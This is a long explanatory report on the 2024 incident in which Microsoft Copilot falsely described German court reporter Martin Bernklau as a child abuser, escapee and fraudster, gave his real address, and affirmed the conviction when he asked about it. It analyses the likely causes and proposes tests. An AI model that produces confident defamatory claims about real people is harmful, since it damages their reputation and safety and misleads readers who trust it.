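# How Microsoft Copilot described a German court reporter as the perpetrator of crimes he had covered

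## Who is Martin Bernklau, and what was Copilot in 2024?

In the summer of 2024 Martin Bernklau, a journalist in the southern German city of Tübingen, typed his name and city into Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot. The answers described him as a convicted child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a fraudster. He was none of these things, but he had reported on trials for such crimes. The public broadcaster SWR reported his story that August, and the AI Incident Database, a public register of harms involving AI systems, lists the case as *Incident 770*, dated 16 August 2024.

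### Bernklau's career

Martin Bernklau was a court reporter in the sense of a journalist who covered trials for newspapers. In American usage, the term often means the stenographer who records what people say at a trial. Bernklau covered the Tübingen district court for decades, according to the SWR report, which the video-translation company alugha publishes with an English transcript. The cases included abuse, violence and fraud. Newspaper articles normally name their authors, so over a long career a court reporter's name appears beside many accounts of other people's crimes.

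By 2024 he had left that beat. According to an Australian television interview about the case, available on Dailymotion, he had moved into arts reporting about a year earlier and was curious how his reviews were doing. He had his own culture blog, which The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered* gives as the reason for his query. Ibrahim (2026), in *AI chatbot falsely accuses journalist of crimes*, a short item for the broadcaster Deutsche Welle, calls him a retired journalist. It seems most likely that he had given up newspaper work but kept writing, which would fit all of these descriptions.

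Bernklau told SWR that he found Copilot through an advert; according to the Australian account, his Microsoft system suggested it. He said he then entered only his name and place of residence, without asking a question or mentioning courts or crimes. The link between his name and the crimes must therefore have come from within the product or from the web pages it searched.

### The product

In 2024, Microsoft used the name Copilot for several products, including a paid tier called Copilot Pro, a company version with stricter data rules, and a Windows assistant that could change a computer's settings. This report is about the free consumer chatbot tied to Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Microsoft launched it in February 2023 as "the new Bing" and renamed it Copilot in Bing that November.

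Copilot combined Bing's search engine with GPT-4, a large language model from the American company OpenAI. A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict which words come next, and Copilot used it to write answers. Bernd Korz, the founder of alugha, who joined the SWR programme from Mannheim, described Copilot as a combination of Bing's search results and ChatGPT. His description was nearly right, but ChatGPT is a separate product, OpenAI's own chatbot, built on the same kind of model.

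Microsoft's fullest account of how the two worked together dates from February 2024, about six months before the case became public. In it, the company says it was changing the product daily. The outline below should still hold for the summer of 2024, but some details may have changed.

### One query, step by step

Part of the work happens before anyone asks a question. Microsoft's *How Bing delivers search results* explains that a program called Bingbot crawls the web for new and updated pages, Bing indexes what it finds, and algorithms rank the indexed pages. The ranking gives heavy weight to relevance, quality and credibility, and freshness. For a name plus a city, relevance would presumably favour pages containing both, which in Bernklau's case could mean an arts review or an old trial report.

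Microsoft calls the text a user types to the chatbot a prompt and the text sent to the search engine a query, because the two can differ. The system processes the prompt and runs one or more web searches. If the prompt is ambiguous, the language model may first add detail to it, which Microsoft calls prompt enrichment. A prompt with only a name and a city is very open-ended, so this may well have happened here. Microsoft says the revised wording appears in the user's chat history, but the SWR report does not mention any revised wording.

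Next the system puts together the input for the language model. It has four parts:

- the user's prompt;
- the recent conversation, if there has been one;
- the metaprompt, a set of standing instructions from Microsoft, for instance to reply in the user's language and to base the answer on the search results;
- text from the top search results.

The model receives all of this and writes a reply a little at a time, each piece a likely continuation of everything before it. The result is a search-grounded answer, which is one that a language model writes after a search engine has supplied it with passages from web pages. The passages make some continuations much more likely than others, which usually keeps the answer close to them. But the model is not copying out a record, so the answer can still depart from the passages.

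Bernklau asked Copilot a follow-up question about its first answer. By then, that answer was part of the recent conversation, and so part of the material for the second answer. Microsoft's definition of a "grounded" response includes the chat history among the sources that can support a statement, along with web results and Bing's own store of fact-checked information. A false sentence in one reply can therefore count as support for the same false sentence in the next.

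Microsoft also used classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories, to flag harmful material in prompts and replies. A flag could lead the system to withhold a reply or change the subject. Microsoft lists inaccurate information among the problems that its classifiers and standing instructions should reduce. But a classifier has no court record to check a sentence against, and a calm, grammatical statement that a man stood trial looks much the same whether it is true or false.

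Finally, the answer appears on the screen with numbered references and a "Learn more" section, which link to search results. Microsoft presents these links as a way for users to check the answer, and they are useful for that, but they are weaker evidence of where a given sentence came from. After the SWR report came out, The Decoder's writer asked Copilot who Martin Bernklau was. The reply correctly described the controversy, evidently on the basis of SWR's reporting. The links beneath it led to videos about the opening of a Hitler museum, the Nuremberg trials and a footballer singing the national anthem in 2006. Only the fourth linked video had anything to do with Bernklau. This was a single test, but it shows that a reply's links can fail to match its content.

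Microsoft disclosed that Copilot, when summarising web pages, might include information that its sources did not contain. The company said its early tests had found this more often with some subjects. It gave calculations, company earnings and share prices, exact dates, and the prices of goods as examples, but not accusations against named people.

### What a model has absorbed and what it is shown

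Two bodies of text therefore lie behind any search-grounded answer, and they reach the model in quite different ways.

The older of the two is the training text. Simon Thorne, who lectures in computing at Cardiff Metropolitan University, describes this route in Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024). During training, the model learns which words tend to occur together and how likely one is to follow another. These relationships are stored as an enormous set of numbers, and in general nobody can look up what those numbers hold about a particular person.

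Thorne puts the training text of GPT-4's predecessors at hundreds of billions of words and supposes that GPT-4 used far more. The text included books, academic journals and news articles. The companies have not disclosed its exact contents, so Thorne's claim that Bernklau's articles "must presumably" have been included is a guess, though a reasonable one, since Bernklau published for decades.

The newer body of text consists of the passages that the search engine retrieves when the user asks a question. The model can use them only during that conversation. They change with the web, so a page published last week can affect an answer today, and a page that drops out of Bing's index no longer affects answers this way. In The Decoder's test, the reply described SWR's report on Bernklau. GPT-4 had finished its training long before that report came out, so the reply almost certainly drew on a web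 search.

When Copilot searches the web, its language model still writes the answer, drawing both on the search results and on what it imperfectly retained from training. The finished answer mixes the two, and a reader cannot tell which phrase came from which source. In a later description of Copilot, Microsoft says that it grounds the chatbot in web results "for certain conversations where users seek information". In other conversations, the model writes from its training alone.

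Thorne attributes Copilot's false claims about Bernklau to its training text, while Korz attributes them to the way Copilot combined search results with what people write online. Which explanation is right affects how to fix the problem, because deleting a web page is much easier than changing what a model has learned in training.

### Hallucination and role confusion

Several accounts of the case use the word "hallucination", which in AI means a fluent statement by a language model that is false or unsupported by its sources. The term is awkward because it suggests a mind that normally sees the world correctly and has briefly failed to, whereas a language model produces true and false sentences by the same procedure. The Decoder makes this point with a phrase borrowed from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's work on bullshit, describing such text as characterised by indifference to whether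 it is true.

The definition covers errors as different as inventing a court ruling and getting a date wrong by a year. Jessica Heesen, the AI expert whom SWR interviewed, described hallucinations as fictitious content that has nothing to do with the truth. Her description fits the invented ruling well but Bernklau's case less well, because much of the material in Copilot's answers was real. He lives in Tübingen, and he reported on abuse and fraud cases tried at the court there. The answers wrongly presented him as the perpetrator.

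Role confusion is an error in which a model names a real person connected with an event but gives that person someone else's part in it, such as describing the reporter as the defendant. Suppose a newspaper prints an article by Anna Weber about a man who admits to stealing bicycles, and a chatbot then describes Anna Weber as a bicycle thief. The name, the theft and the confession are all in the article, but the chatbot has lost the relation between them. The article conveys that relation only by placing Weber's name at the top of the page.

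heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* describes the error in these terms, as a mix-up of the accused and the reporter, and points out who else is exposed to it: judges, lawyers and anyone whose profession brings them close to defendants or convicts. Their names too appear again and again next to crimes they did not commit.

Role confusion differs from a mix-up of namesakes. The Decoder's writer has seen Perplexity, an AI search service, blend the biographies of different people who share a name. Role confusion can occur even when only one person in the story has that name. A more precise search for the name would not help, because the search has already found the right person.

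### Where he could turn

Bernklau could turn to three kinds of institution, each with a different purpose. Germany has no single office for people whom a chatbot has described falsely.

The public prosecutor's office investigates suspected crimes and decides whether to charge someone. A member of the public only has to file a complaint, and the state pays for the investigation. Bernklau filed a criminal complaint, but the prosecutor in Tübingen rejected it.

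A data-protection authority supervises how companies and public bodies handle information about people. It enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union law that gives people rights over data about them, including accuracy, correction and erasure. Anyone may complain to such an authority without a lawyer, and it can raise the matter with the company and issue orders. When a company operates across borders, the lead authority under the GDPR is the one in the country where the company has its main EU establishment. Microsoft runs its European business from Dublin, and according to the Australian interview, the German data-protection office directed its inquiry about Bernklau there.

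A civil court decides disputes between private parties. Bernklau could sue Microsoft and ask the court to forbid the statements or award him money. In Germany, such a claim usually rests on the general right of personality, which protects a person's reputation and private life and can support a court order against false statements. A civil court acts only if someone sues, and that person has to pay to start the case. Bernklau consulted a lawyer, who told him that a case would be very expensive and that he couldn't know how long it would take or whether it would end well.

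## What did Copilot say about him, and how well is it documented?

Most of what is public about the exchange comes from Bernklau himself, in a short television film that the reporter Markus Beschorner made for SWR. In alugha's transcript, he repeats several of the answers Copilot gave when he typed "Martin Bernklau, Tübingen". The answers all use his name, but they give different ages and crimes, and one gives a different home town.

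### The answers

Copilot's best-documented answer described a 54-year-old man with Bernklau's name and from his town who faced charges of abusing children and wards (young people in an adult's care). That is the version Bernklau gives in the film. heise online prints a longer one, in which the man confessed in court and "was ashamed and remorseful". The longer version reads like the opening of a short trial report, and someone who had never heard of Bernklau would see nothing odd in it.

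Bernklau also mentions an answer about a father who had repeatedly abused his stepdaughter for years. The father could be the 54-year-old, described in more detail, or a different man.

Another answer described him as a 37-year-old drug addict with a criminal record, an escapee and a hostage-taker. The Decoder mentions a dramatic escape from a psychiatric hospital, which is presumably the same story. The man in this answer came from a different town, although Bernklau had typed Tübingen. Bernklau also could not have been 37, because he had been reporting on courts for decades.

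The last of the known personas was an undertaker who exploited grieving women. The Decoder cites SWR for this, but it is not in SWR's film, so SWR probably published something else as well, most likely a written report with further examples.

Most press accounts reduce these stories to three labels: child abuser, psychiatric escapee and fraudster. The labels are fair summaries, but they omit the small details (an age, a stepdaughter, a show of remorse) that would have made each answer believable. They may also omit other accusations. According to the Australian interview on Dailymotion, Copilot described Bernklau as guilty of "many, many other crimes", though the interview gives no further examples.

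Nobody has reported whether he received all these answers in one conversation or in several. Several seems more likely, because he told The Register, a British technology site, that things had been changing daily and even hourly, as quoted by the technology news site Futurism. The same query can bring different answers at different times, because the search results change and the language model can produce any of several likely continuations. Anyone who compared the answers that gave his age as 37 and 54 would have noticed the contradiction, but someone who looked him up once, such as an editor, would have seen only one answer.

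### The address and the follow-up question

Along with the false stories, Copilot gave an address, a telephone number and directions. According to heise online, it provided the address and number without a separate question, but the directions only on request. All the press accounts treat these details as Bernklau's real ones, and the Australian reporter describes the directions as a route map to his house.

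The true details made the false ones worse. A neighbour or colleague who recognised Bernklau's address would have had good reason to think the rest was about him, and a stranger who believed he was a child abuser would have known where to find him. It is unclear where Copilot got the address. German law requires many websites to give the operator's name and address, so Bernklau's blog is one possible source, but no report confirms this.

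Bernklau then asked Copilot whether he was really a convicted father. By his account in the film, the reply was that yes, he really was a father, and that it was unfortunate that "someone with such a criminal past" had a family.

Bernklau had asked in a single question whether he was a father and whether he had a conviction. The "yes" in the reply referred to his being a father. Copilot treated the conviction as fact and passed judgment on it in the next sentence. The quoted answer about the 54-year-old mentions a charge and a confession but no verdict. Bernklau may have seen the word "convicted" in another answer, or he may have introduced it himself when he summed up what he had read.

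heise online describes this reply as Copilot presenting itself as a moral authority. That is how it must have felt to read, but the regret does not show that anything had weighed the evidence against him. A sentence of disapproval is a likely thing to follow a description of a child abuser, and the earlier answer had supplied one. For the user, the practical effect was that asking again, which is the easiest check available, made the accusation firmer.

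### When it happened

The AI Incident Database gives the date as 16 August 2024, which is probably when the story became public. Bernklau must have first seen the answers earlier, because by the time SWR reported on the case, he had already sought help from a data-protection authority, and the false answers had disappeared and come back after three days. The prosecutor had also rejected his criminal complaint, according to heise online's summary of SWR's report.

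A better clue is his remark to The Register that things had been changing "for three months". The Register covered the story after SWR, so he was probably speaking in the second half of August, which would put the discovery in about May 2024. If he meant that the answers had begun to change three months earlier, the discovery was before that.

| When | What happened | How firm the date is |
|---|---|---|
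| About May 2024, perhaps earlier | Bernklau tries Copilot and finds the false answers | Inferred from his "three months", as Futurism relays it |
| Between then and mid-August 2024 | He files a criminal complaint, which the prosecutor rejects; a data-protection authority contacts Microsoft; the answers vanish and return | The order of the two complaints is unknown |
| About 16 August 2024 | SWR's report makes the case public | The month is firm; the day rests on the AI Incident Database |
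| Soon afterwards | heise online, The Decoder, The Register and Futurism take up the story | Probably still August |
| 22 September 2024 | Copilot gives a user in the United States a corrected answer about him | Firm; Nieman Lab shows the answer |
| 23 September 2024 | Nieman Lab republishes Simon Thorne's article on the case | Firm |
| About November 2024 | In the Australian interview, a reporter who has spoken to Bernklau says that his name now brings up nothing in Copilot | Approximate |
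| 4 May 2026 | Deutsche Welle carries Ibrahim's item | Firm |

The documentation has a long gap between the autumn of 2024 and May 2026. Ibrahim's short item reports that Bernklau "initially failed" when he sought legal action. The word "initially" suggests he may have tried again, but the item mentions no second attempt or later result.

### How strong the evidence is

No full log of the conversation is public, as far as is known. A log would include the exact prompts, their dates, the order of the answers and any web links that Copilot displayed beneath them. Without one, the story depends on other evidence, which is stronger for some parts than for others.

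The answer about the 54-year-old is the best documented. Bernklau says it on camera, and heise online quotes almost the same sentence, with more after it. The two English versions are separate translations of what is evidently one German sentence. Someone describing an answer from memory would be unlikely to produce the same sentence twice, so there was probably a fixed text, such as a screenshot or a copy of the chat that SWR had.

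The exact wording of the description of a 37-year-old is less certain. Bernklau puts it in the first person ("I was a 37-year-old drug addict"), so he is clearly retelling Copilot's answer and may have merged several sentences into one. The follow-up exchange is somewhat better documented. Beschorner narrates the question and Bernklau gives the reply. Both heise online and The Decoder repeat the remark about his family, but they take it from SWR, so they don't independently confirm it. The undertaker description has the weakest support of the four, because this report has only summaries of SWR's reporting on it, without a full quoted sentence.

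Translation adds some further uncertainty. Bernklau was presumably reading German, but alugha's transcript is in English, heise online translated its article with technical assistance, and Futurism ran his words to SWR through Google Translate. This explains some small differences between the accounts. Heise online has "wards" where The Decoder has "dependents", and one version has the man "accused" where another has him "charged". These are almost certainly translations of the same German words, so readers can't infer much from a single English word in any of these quotations, including the "yes" about fatherhood.

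The bigger weakness is that so much of the coverage goes back to one person, Bernklau. Of the three press reports listed in the AI Incident Database, those by heise online and The Decoder both drew on SWR, and The Register's added another interview with Bernklau, judging by what Futurism relays from it. The Australian reporter spoke to him too. The interviews are useful because his story stayed the same, but nobody else in the coverage claims to have seen the original answers appear on a screen.

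No one published an independent reproduction of Copilot's false answers. The Decoder ran its test after SWR's report was online, too late to count as one, and the September answer shown by Nieman Lab had already been corrected. SWR's film reports that the same false stories returned after a three-day absence, but it doesn't identify who typed the query. The claim that similar searches produced similar falsehoods comes from Bernklau himself, in the Australian interview.

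Microsoft's response is indirect evidence that Copilot produced the statements. When SWR asked about the case, the company pointed to its terms of use. According to Bernklau, it also promised the data-protection authority that it would delete the false content. Microsoft did not dispute in either response that Copilot had produced the statements, and there is no sign that it ever did, although it was the one party with both access to the records and a motive to deny the story.

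There is little reasonable doubt that Copilot repeatedly described Bernklau as a criminal and gave his contact details. The evidence for how often this happened is much weaker, and it is unclear whether other users saw the same answers before August 2024.

The explanation for the false statements also became firmer as the story spread. The Decoder writes that Bernklau "believes" they may stem from his court reporting. heise online says outright that the child abuser, the escapee and the fraudster were all defendants in cases he had covered, and Nieman Lab does much the same. They are probably right, since the answers read so much like trial reports and the crimes are of the kinds he wrote about. But none of these accounts compares one of Copilot's answers with one of his articles to show that the details match. There is a good reason not to publish such a comparison, since it would point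 readers to the real defendants, some of whom may have served their sentences long ago.

### Mistakes in the coverage

Reports differ on who the undertaker's victims were. The Decoder describes them as grieving women, heise online has a "widow cheat" and Futurism has grieving widows. Thorne's article on Nieman Lab has a conman preying on "widowers", which is most likely a slip for "widows". In the Australian interview's version, Bernklau had defrauded "the elderly", which may be a loose paraphrase of widows or may come from an answer that the other reports do not mention. The versions closest to SWR agree that the victims were women, and they are the ones to follow.

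There is no good evidence that Bernklau ever brought a civil case against Microsoft, though some online summaries also say he sued. SWR reported that he had hired a lawyer, but that doesn't mean he filed a lawsuit. When asked about legal cases in the Australian interview a few months later, the reporter said Bernklau was "considering it". Ibrahim's line about a failed attempt at legal action could mean that a court had ruled against him, but it fits the rejected criminal complaint at least as well, and she mentions no judgment.

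Thorne's article states that Mark Walters, an American radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement, "successfully sued" OpenAI in 2023, but the later Australian interview describes the case as still before the courts. Readers who relied on Thorne's account would have been too optimistic about Bernklau's prospects.

The unrelated video links came from The Decoder's test and were not sources that Copilot gave Bernklau, though the two are easy to confuse. Which links he saw, if any, is unknown. This is a serious gap, because a link to one of his old trial reports would have been the best available clue to how the error arose.

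heise online names the data-protection office as the Bavarian one, which is probably correct even though Tübingen lies in the neighbouring state of Baden-Württemberg. Bernklau also told The Register that Microsoft had made its promise to the Bavarian officer. Microsoft's German subsidiary has its head office in Munich, the Bavarian capital, which may be why the matter went there.

### The harm he describes

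Bernklau told The Register that his first reaction was a "mixture of shock, horror, and disbelieving laughter". He said the answers were too crazy to believe, but also too threatening. He could laugh at the claim that he had been an undertaker because he knew it was false, but he could not know who else had read it or whether they also had his address.

He described the injury to SWR in more legal terms. He said that being labelled a criminal under his full name affected him severely and violated his human dignity and his personal rights. Both terms have legal meaning in Germany. The first article of the constitution protects human dignity, and by "personal rights" he most likely meant the general right of personality. The deleted answers had since returned, and he said he hoped that it would stop at some point.

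Futurism calls the episode traumatizing but does not quote Bernklau using that word. None of the accounts reports that a stranger came to his house, that he lost work or that an acquaintance believed the answers, though such things may still have happened. Copilot showed its answers separately to each person who asked, so if an editor read one and decided not to call Bernklau, he would have had no way to find out. A false newspaper story has a known readership, and the person it harms can at least find out where it appeared.

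The two experts in SWR's programme differed somewhat on how unusual the case was. Jessica Heesen had not come across one as severe, but thought it could happen to anyone. Bernd Korz agreed that it was extreme, but said hallucinations in general were "the rule". He added that the answers sounded so professional and coherent that people could have trouble telling them from reality.

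## Why would a chatbot mistake the reporter for the defendant?

Neither Microsoft nor any authority is known to have published an analysis of the error, so every explanation of its cause is inferred, mostly from Copilot's answers. One explanation is that GPT-4 learned to associate Bernklau's name with crime during its training. The other is that Bing found his old trial reports when he typed his name, and the model misread them. The second fits the known details better, although patterns learned in training probably contributed to the misreading.

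### A name surrounded by crimes

Thorne, the computing lecturer whose article Nieman Lab republished, holds the first view. He says Bernklau's name appeared so often near words about abuse, violence and fraud in the training text that those words became the most likely to accompany it, so the model produces them when a user types the name.

Training adjusts a model's numbers when it predicts the next word badly. If passages containing "Martin Bernklau" often go on to mention a court, a charge and a confession, the name alone makes the model more likely to produce those words, even if it hasn't learned that he wrote the passages.

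Thorne's account explains why the crimes match Bernklau's beat, and why a query that didn't mention crime brought them up. The form of the query may also have contributed to the error. German newspaper articles often open with the reporter's name, then the city, then the story, and "Martin Bernklau, Tübingen" resembles this format. In a newspaper archive, the text most likely to follow it is the first sentence of one of his articles. This is speculation, and chatbots are further trained to respond to users instead of simply continuing the text, but a bare name and city give them very little to respond to.

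Word association alone doesn't fully explain the mistake, though. "Martin Bernklau reported on abuse trials" uses nearly the same vocabulary as "Martin Bernklau stood trial for abuse", so a model that tracked only which words go together would be no more likely to produce the second sentence than the first.

Language models do track more than that, but it is less clear how reliably they track roles. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* They started from 94 sentences such as "the lawyer saved the author". For each one, they wrote a version with the roles swapped ("the author saved the lawyer"), a passive version that kept the roles ("the author was saved by the lawyer"), and two versions with near-synonyms. They fed the sentences to four language models and compared the patterns of internal activity.

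If roles mattered most, a sentence should resemble its passive version more than the version with the roles swapped. In the models, similarity followed grammatical form instead, and it made no clear difference whether the roles were the same or reversed. When 120 people rated pairs of these sentences for similarity, their ratings did reflect the roles. Some attention heads in the models (components that carry information from one word to another) captured the roles reliably, but this information had a weaker influence in the models than in human judgments.

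This evidence is at most suggestive for Copilot. The largest of the four models had 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and was almost certainly far smaller than GPT-4. Denning and colleagues also deliberately left out models that, like GPT-4, had extra training on human feedback. Their sentences name both people and join them with a verb, whereas a byline has no verb.

Thorne's article also leaves out web search, which could have put Bernklau's articles in front of the model on the day.

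### True articles, misread

In the second explanation, Bing's search worked correctly, but the model described the reporter as the defendant when it wrote its answer. The articles were accurate, so there was nothing on the web to correct.

In the SWR programme that alugha transcribed, Korz said the chatbot might mix in Reddit posts. Nobody has pointed to such a post about Bernklau, and the answers sound like court reports rather than gossip.

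If the model did misread the reporter's articles, the error belongs to a known class. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) separates hallucinations that contradict the model's input from those that contradict its training text or the outside world. In an example of the first class, DeepSeek-V3 was asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered two or three each time, although the word has only one. A model can likewise contradict a trial report in its input.

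Systems that answer from search results make such errors fairly often. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined whether the fault usually lies with the retrieved text or with the model's use of it. They call a context sufficient if it contains enough information to answer the question definitively. Labelling thousands of passages by hand would take a long time, so they used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, after checking it against 115 difficult examples that people had labelled. Its labels matched the human labels on 93% of these examples.

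They then examined how models answered with each kind of context, using questions from three public test sets. Models got a fair number of questions wrong even when the context was sufficient. When it was insufficient, the larger models, among them OpenAI's GPT-4o, often gave wrong answers when they should have declined to answer. Insufficient context was also common. In one test set, which requires combining facts from several passages, 55.4% of the questions lacked sufficient context.

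Joren and colleagues give an example similar to Bernklau's case. If a passage mentions that Bob's mother was born in New York, a model should not conclude that Bob was born there too. Nor should it conclude that a reporter committed a crime because his name appears near a description of it. A trial report with its byline intact is enough to show that Bernklau is a journalist, but a fragment that has lost the layout may not be enough to establish anything about him.

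These experiments used questions with short factual answers, not the names of private people, so they do not measure how often Copilot confused roles in 2024. But they show that a model can answer wrongly even when it is given the right page.

### What the ages and places suggest

Copilot's answers contain specific details that look like text from particular articles. The best-documented answer describes a 54-year-old man, and the longer version in heise online connects him with both Tübingen and another district in the region, although Bernklau had typed only Tübingen. A report on a trial in Tübingen of a man from the other district would contain both places. The 37-year-old in another answer came from a different town. If Copilot had invented the details from "Martin Bernklau, Tübingen" alone, it would probably not have placed him somewhere else.

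Specific details are weaker evidence than they seem, however, because models also make them up. Adam Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none in the right season. They also asked three popular chatbots for the title of his dissertation, and all three gave wrong titles.

Copilot's birthday guesses changed each time, but the SWR film reports that it repeated "the same stories" after a three-day break, as one would expect if the stories had a fixed source. The film doesn't compare the answers line by line, so "the same" may only mean the same kind of accusation.

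A result from Kalai and colleagues gives another reason to suspect the search results. They consider facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, which a model can only know from having seen them. Their theory predicts that after the first stage of training, the share of these facts a model gets wrong will be at least the share that appears only once in its training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Models make few errors on facts that appear often, such as Einstein's birthday.

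A defendant's age in a regional trial also follows no pattern, and a local newspaper may have printed it only once or twice, so GPT-4 would have been unlikely to reproduce it correctly from training. If the ages 54 and 37 match defendants in Bernklau's articles, the model probably had those articles in its input. If they match nobody, the model probably made them up, and Thorne's explanation looks better. Nobody has published a comparison of the ages with the articles.

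The change in Copilot's answers after SWR's report shows that the web could alter what it wrote about Bernklau within days. The Decoder got a similar answer from Perplexity, which also drew on the SWR article. The change is often taken as support for the retrieval explanation, but it doesn't show where the false answers came from months before the corrected one in August, since Copilot may not have searched the web in every conversation. Later answers don't help either, because Microsoft had by then set up a prepared reply about the case.

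On balance, I-don't-know territory remains large, but the two places in one sentence and the recurring stories favour misread articles over free association.

### The only full name on the page

Another factor could explain why a model would misread a German trial report in particular. The explanation below is an inference that nobody is known to have tested on Bernklau's articles.

German newspapers usually don't name defendants in ordinary trials. Section 8 of the German Press Code, the press's own rules of conduct, allows reports to identify a suspect or offender only where the public interest outweighs that person's interests. Reporters therefore write "a 54-year-old" or "the accused", and the byline may be the only full name on the page.

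Here is an invented article by an invented reporter:

> By Jonas Ahlfeld
>
> Tübingen. A 54-year-old man from a nearby village went on trial on Tuesday for setting fire to his own barn. He confessed and told the court that he was ashamed. The judges will announce their verdict next week.

Suppose someone types "Jonas Ahlfeld, Tübingen" into a chatbot that answers from search results. The search engine correctly finds this page, because both the name and the city are on it. The system then passes text from the page to the model, and the byline may lose the small type and separate line that mark it as a byline. The word "by" may drop out too. Even if it stays, it is less clear in German, because "von" also means "from" and "of". The model could end up with a name, a city and three sentences in a row.

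The model now has to write something about Jonas Ahlfeld. The text gives his name without saying who he is, and it describes a defendant without naming him. A newspaper reader would know that these are two different men, but the wording alone doesn't rule out that they are the same man. If the model combines the name and the description, its answer begins "A 54-year-old man named Jonas Ahlfeld". "He" in the next sentences then refers to Ahlfeld, so Ahlfeld appears to have confessed, to be ashamed and to be waiting for a verdict. The model has copied nearly everything correctly, and its only mistake is in the first few words.

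Copilot's real answer has the same construction. In heise online's translation, it begins "A 54-year-old man named Martin Bernklau". With its age, district and type of charge, the sentence would pass as the opening of a normal German trial report, except that a newspaper would have left out the name.

This idea has problems. Trial reports often name the judge or the lawyers, so the byline isn't always the only name available. Bernklau also had a culture blog, where it should have been obvious that he was the author, so a passage from it should have produced a harmless answer. If given a complete article and asked who wrote it, GPT-4 would almost certainly have answered correctly. The idea therefore needs another cause to explain the error, such as a badly cut passage or a strong tendency in the model to treat names in crime reports as defendants' names.

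If this explanation is right, chatbots should mistake court reporters for defendants less often in Britain and the United States than in Germany. Newspapers in those two countries usually print defendants' names, so a trial report contains a more likely name for the defendant than the reporter's.

### How common patterns crowd out rare ones

The expectation about whom crime reports name would come from training. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines how a common pattern can displace a rarer one, even when everything in the training text is true. For instance, a model asked for a famous singer in North Korea may name the country's leader, Kim Jong Un, because the words "North Korea" are strongly associated with him and the word "singer" has too little effect on the answer.

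To measure this, they trained models from scratch on artificial statements. The statements came in pairs that shared most of their wording but differed in one short part, and this part determined the correct ending. One kind of statement appeared more often than the other, in ratios from 2:1 up to 100:1. The researchers then gave the model the beginning of a rare statement and measured how often it produced the common ending. They divided this by how often the model completed the common statements correctly, which gives the relative hallucination rate, R. It grew with the ratio P according to

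R(P) = α log(P / P_c)

where α and P_c are constants that they fitted to the results. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of the ratio adds the same amount. Going from 5:1 to 10:1 raises the error rate as much as going from 50:1 to 100:1.

The same kind of law also held for the length of the whole statement relative to the short part that mattered, and for the size of the model. Larger models did worse, contrary to the usual hope that scale will fix such errors. The researchers then used the laws to predict error rates in existing models that they had trained further on made-up facts. The predictions were off by 8% on average.

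They also show the effect of length with GPT-4o and Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat in a sealed box may be alive or dead. When they asked briefly about putting a *dead* cat in the box, GPT-4o correctly gave it no chance of being alive. When they added the usual details, such as the radioactive material, the word "dead" made up a much smaller part of the question, and GPT-4o gave the cat a 50% chance, the answer to the famous version.

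A byline is two or three words at the top of an article that may run to several hundred, and nearly everything below it describes someone else. In news text generally, when a sentence contains a full name, a charge and a confession, the name usually belongs to the accused. If this pattern overshadowed the byline, the model would have treated Bernklau as the accused.

Zhang and colleagues did not test bylines, so this is an extension of their work. They also could not examine the training text of closed models such as GPT-4o, so nobody outside the companies can work out the relevant ratio. But the extension would show how both explanations could be partly right, with Copilot getting the article from its search and its expectation about whom the article named from its training.

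### How to find out

Microsoft's logs would be the best evidence, if they still exist. They could show what query the system sent to Bing, which pages Bing returned and which passages the model received. A passage about the trial of a 54-year-old from the right district would come close to proving that the model misread an article. If the passages contained nothing about crime, the accusation must have come from training. The links on the user's screen are much weaker evidence, because they had little to do with the answer in The Decoder's test.

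Bernklau or one of his former editors could also compare the answers with his archive in private, without pointing anyone to the real defendants.

| Check | If the accusation came from training | If the model misread search results |
|---|---|---|
| Compare ages and places with his articles | They match nothing, or only by chance | They match particular trials |
| Repeat the query with web search switched off | The accusations continue | They stop or become much vaguer |
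| Remove his trial reports from the search results | Little changes | The accusations stop |
| Ask about an invented reporter whose articles the model has never seen | No confusion | Confusion still occurs |

The last check is the easiest for outsiders to run. A researcher could write a few dozen short trial reports under invented bylines, name the defendant in only half of them, and ask a search-grounded model who each reporter is. If the model mistook reporters for defendants mainly when the defendant was unnamed, that would support the idea that the error happens because the reporter's name is the only one on the page. Running the same reports with and without the word "by" would show whether the model uses that word. Zhang and colleagues find overshadowed words in a similar way, by hiding a word in the prompt and checking how much the model's predictions change. If they hardly change,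 the word had little influence.

*MemFail* (2026), a test of chatbots' memory systems, comes close to this design. It uses essays of 10 to 15 sentences about a named person, with three questions for each essay. Some questions ask about a different person who doesn't appear in the essay, so the right response is that there is no information. A test for role confusion would need a harder case, in which the person's name appears on the page but the story is about somebody else.

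Copilot has changed since 2024, so no experiment today can fully settle what happened then. An experiment could show that a chatbot that answers from search results makes this mistake, and under what conditions, but establishing that the mistake caused Copilot's false claims about Bernklau would require the logs.

### Why did it answer at all?

Copilot could have replied that it had no reliable information about Bernklau. Heesen says in the SWR film that Copilot is "eager to answer and generates something". Kalai and colleagues attribute this apparent eagerness to how developers score their models.

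Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right can expect 0.3 points if it guesses and gets zero if it declines. Guessing scores better on average however small the chance, so a developer who tunes a model for high scores also tunes it to guess. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave some, but could still score an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contained a hallucination.

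The proposed remedy is to deduct points for mistakes and tell the model how many. Suppose a correct answer earns one point and declining earns zero. If the model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure, a wrong answer should lose nine points. At exactly 90%, the expected gain of 0.9 cancels the expected loss of 0.1 × 9. At 30%, the expected score for answering is 0.3 − 0.7 × 9, or −6, so declining is better.

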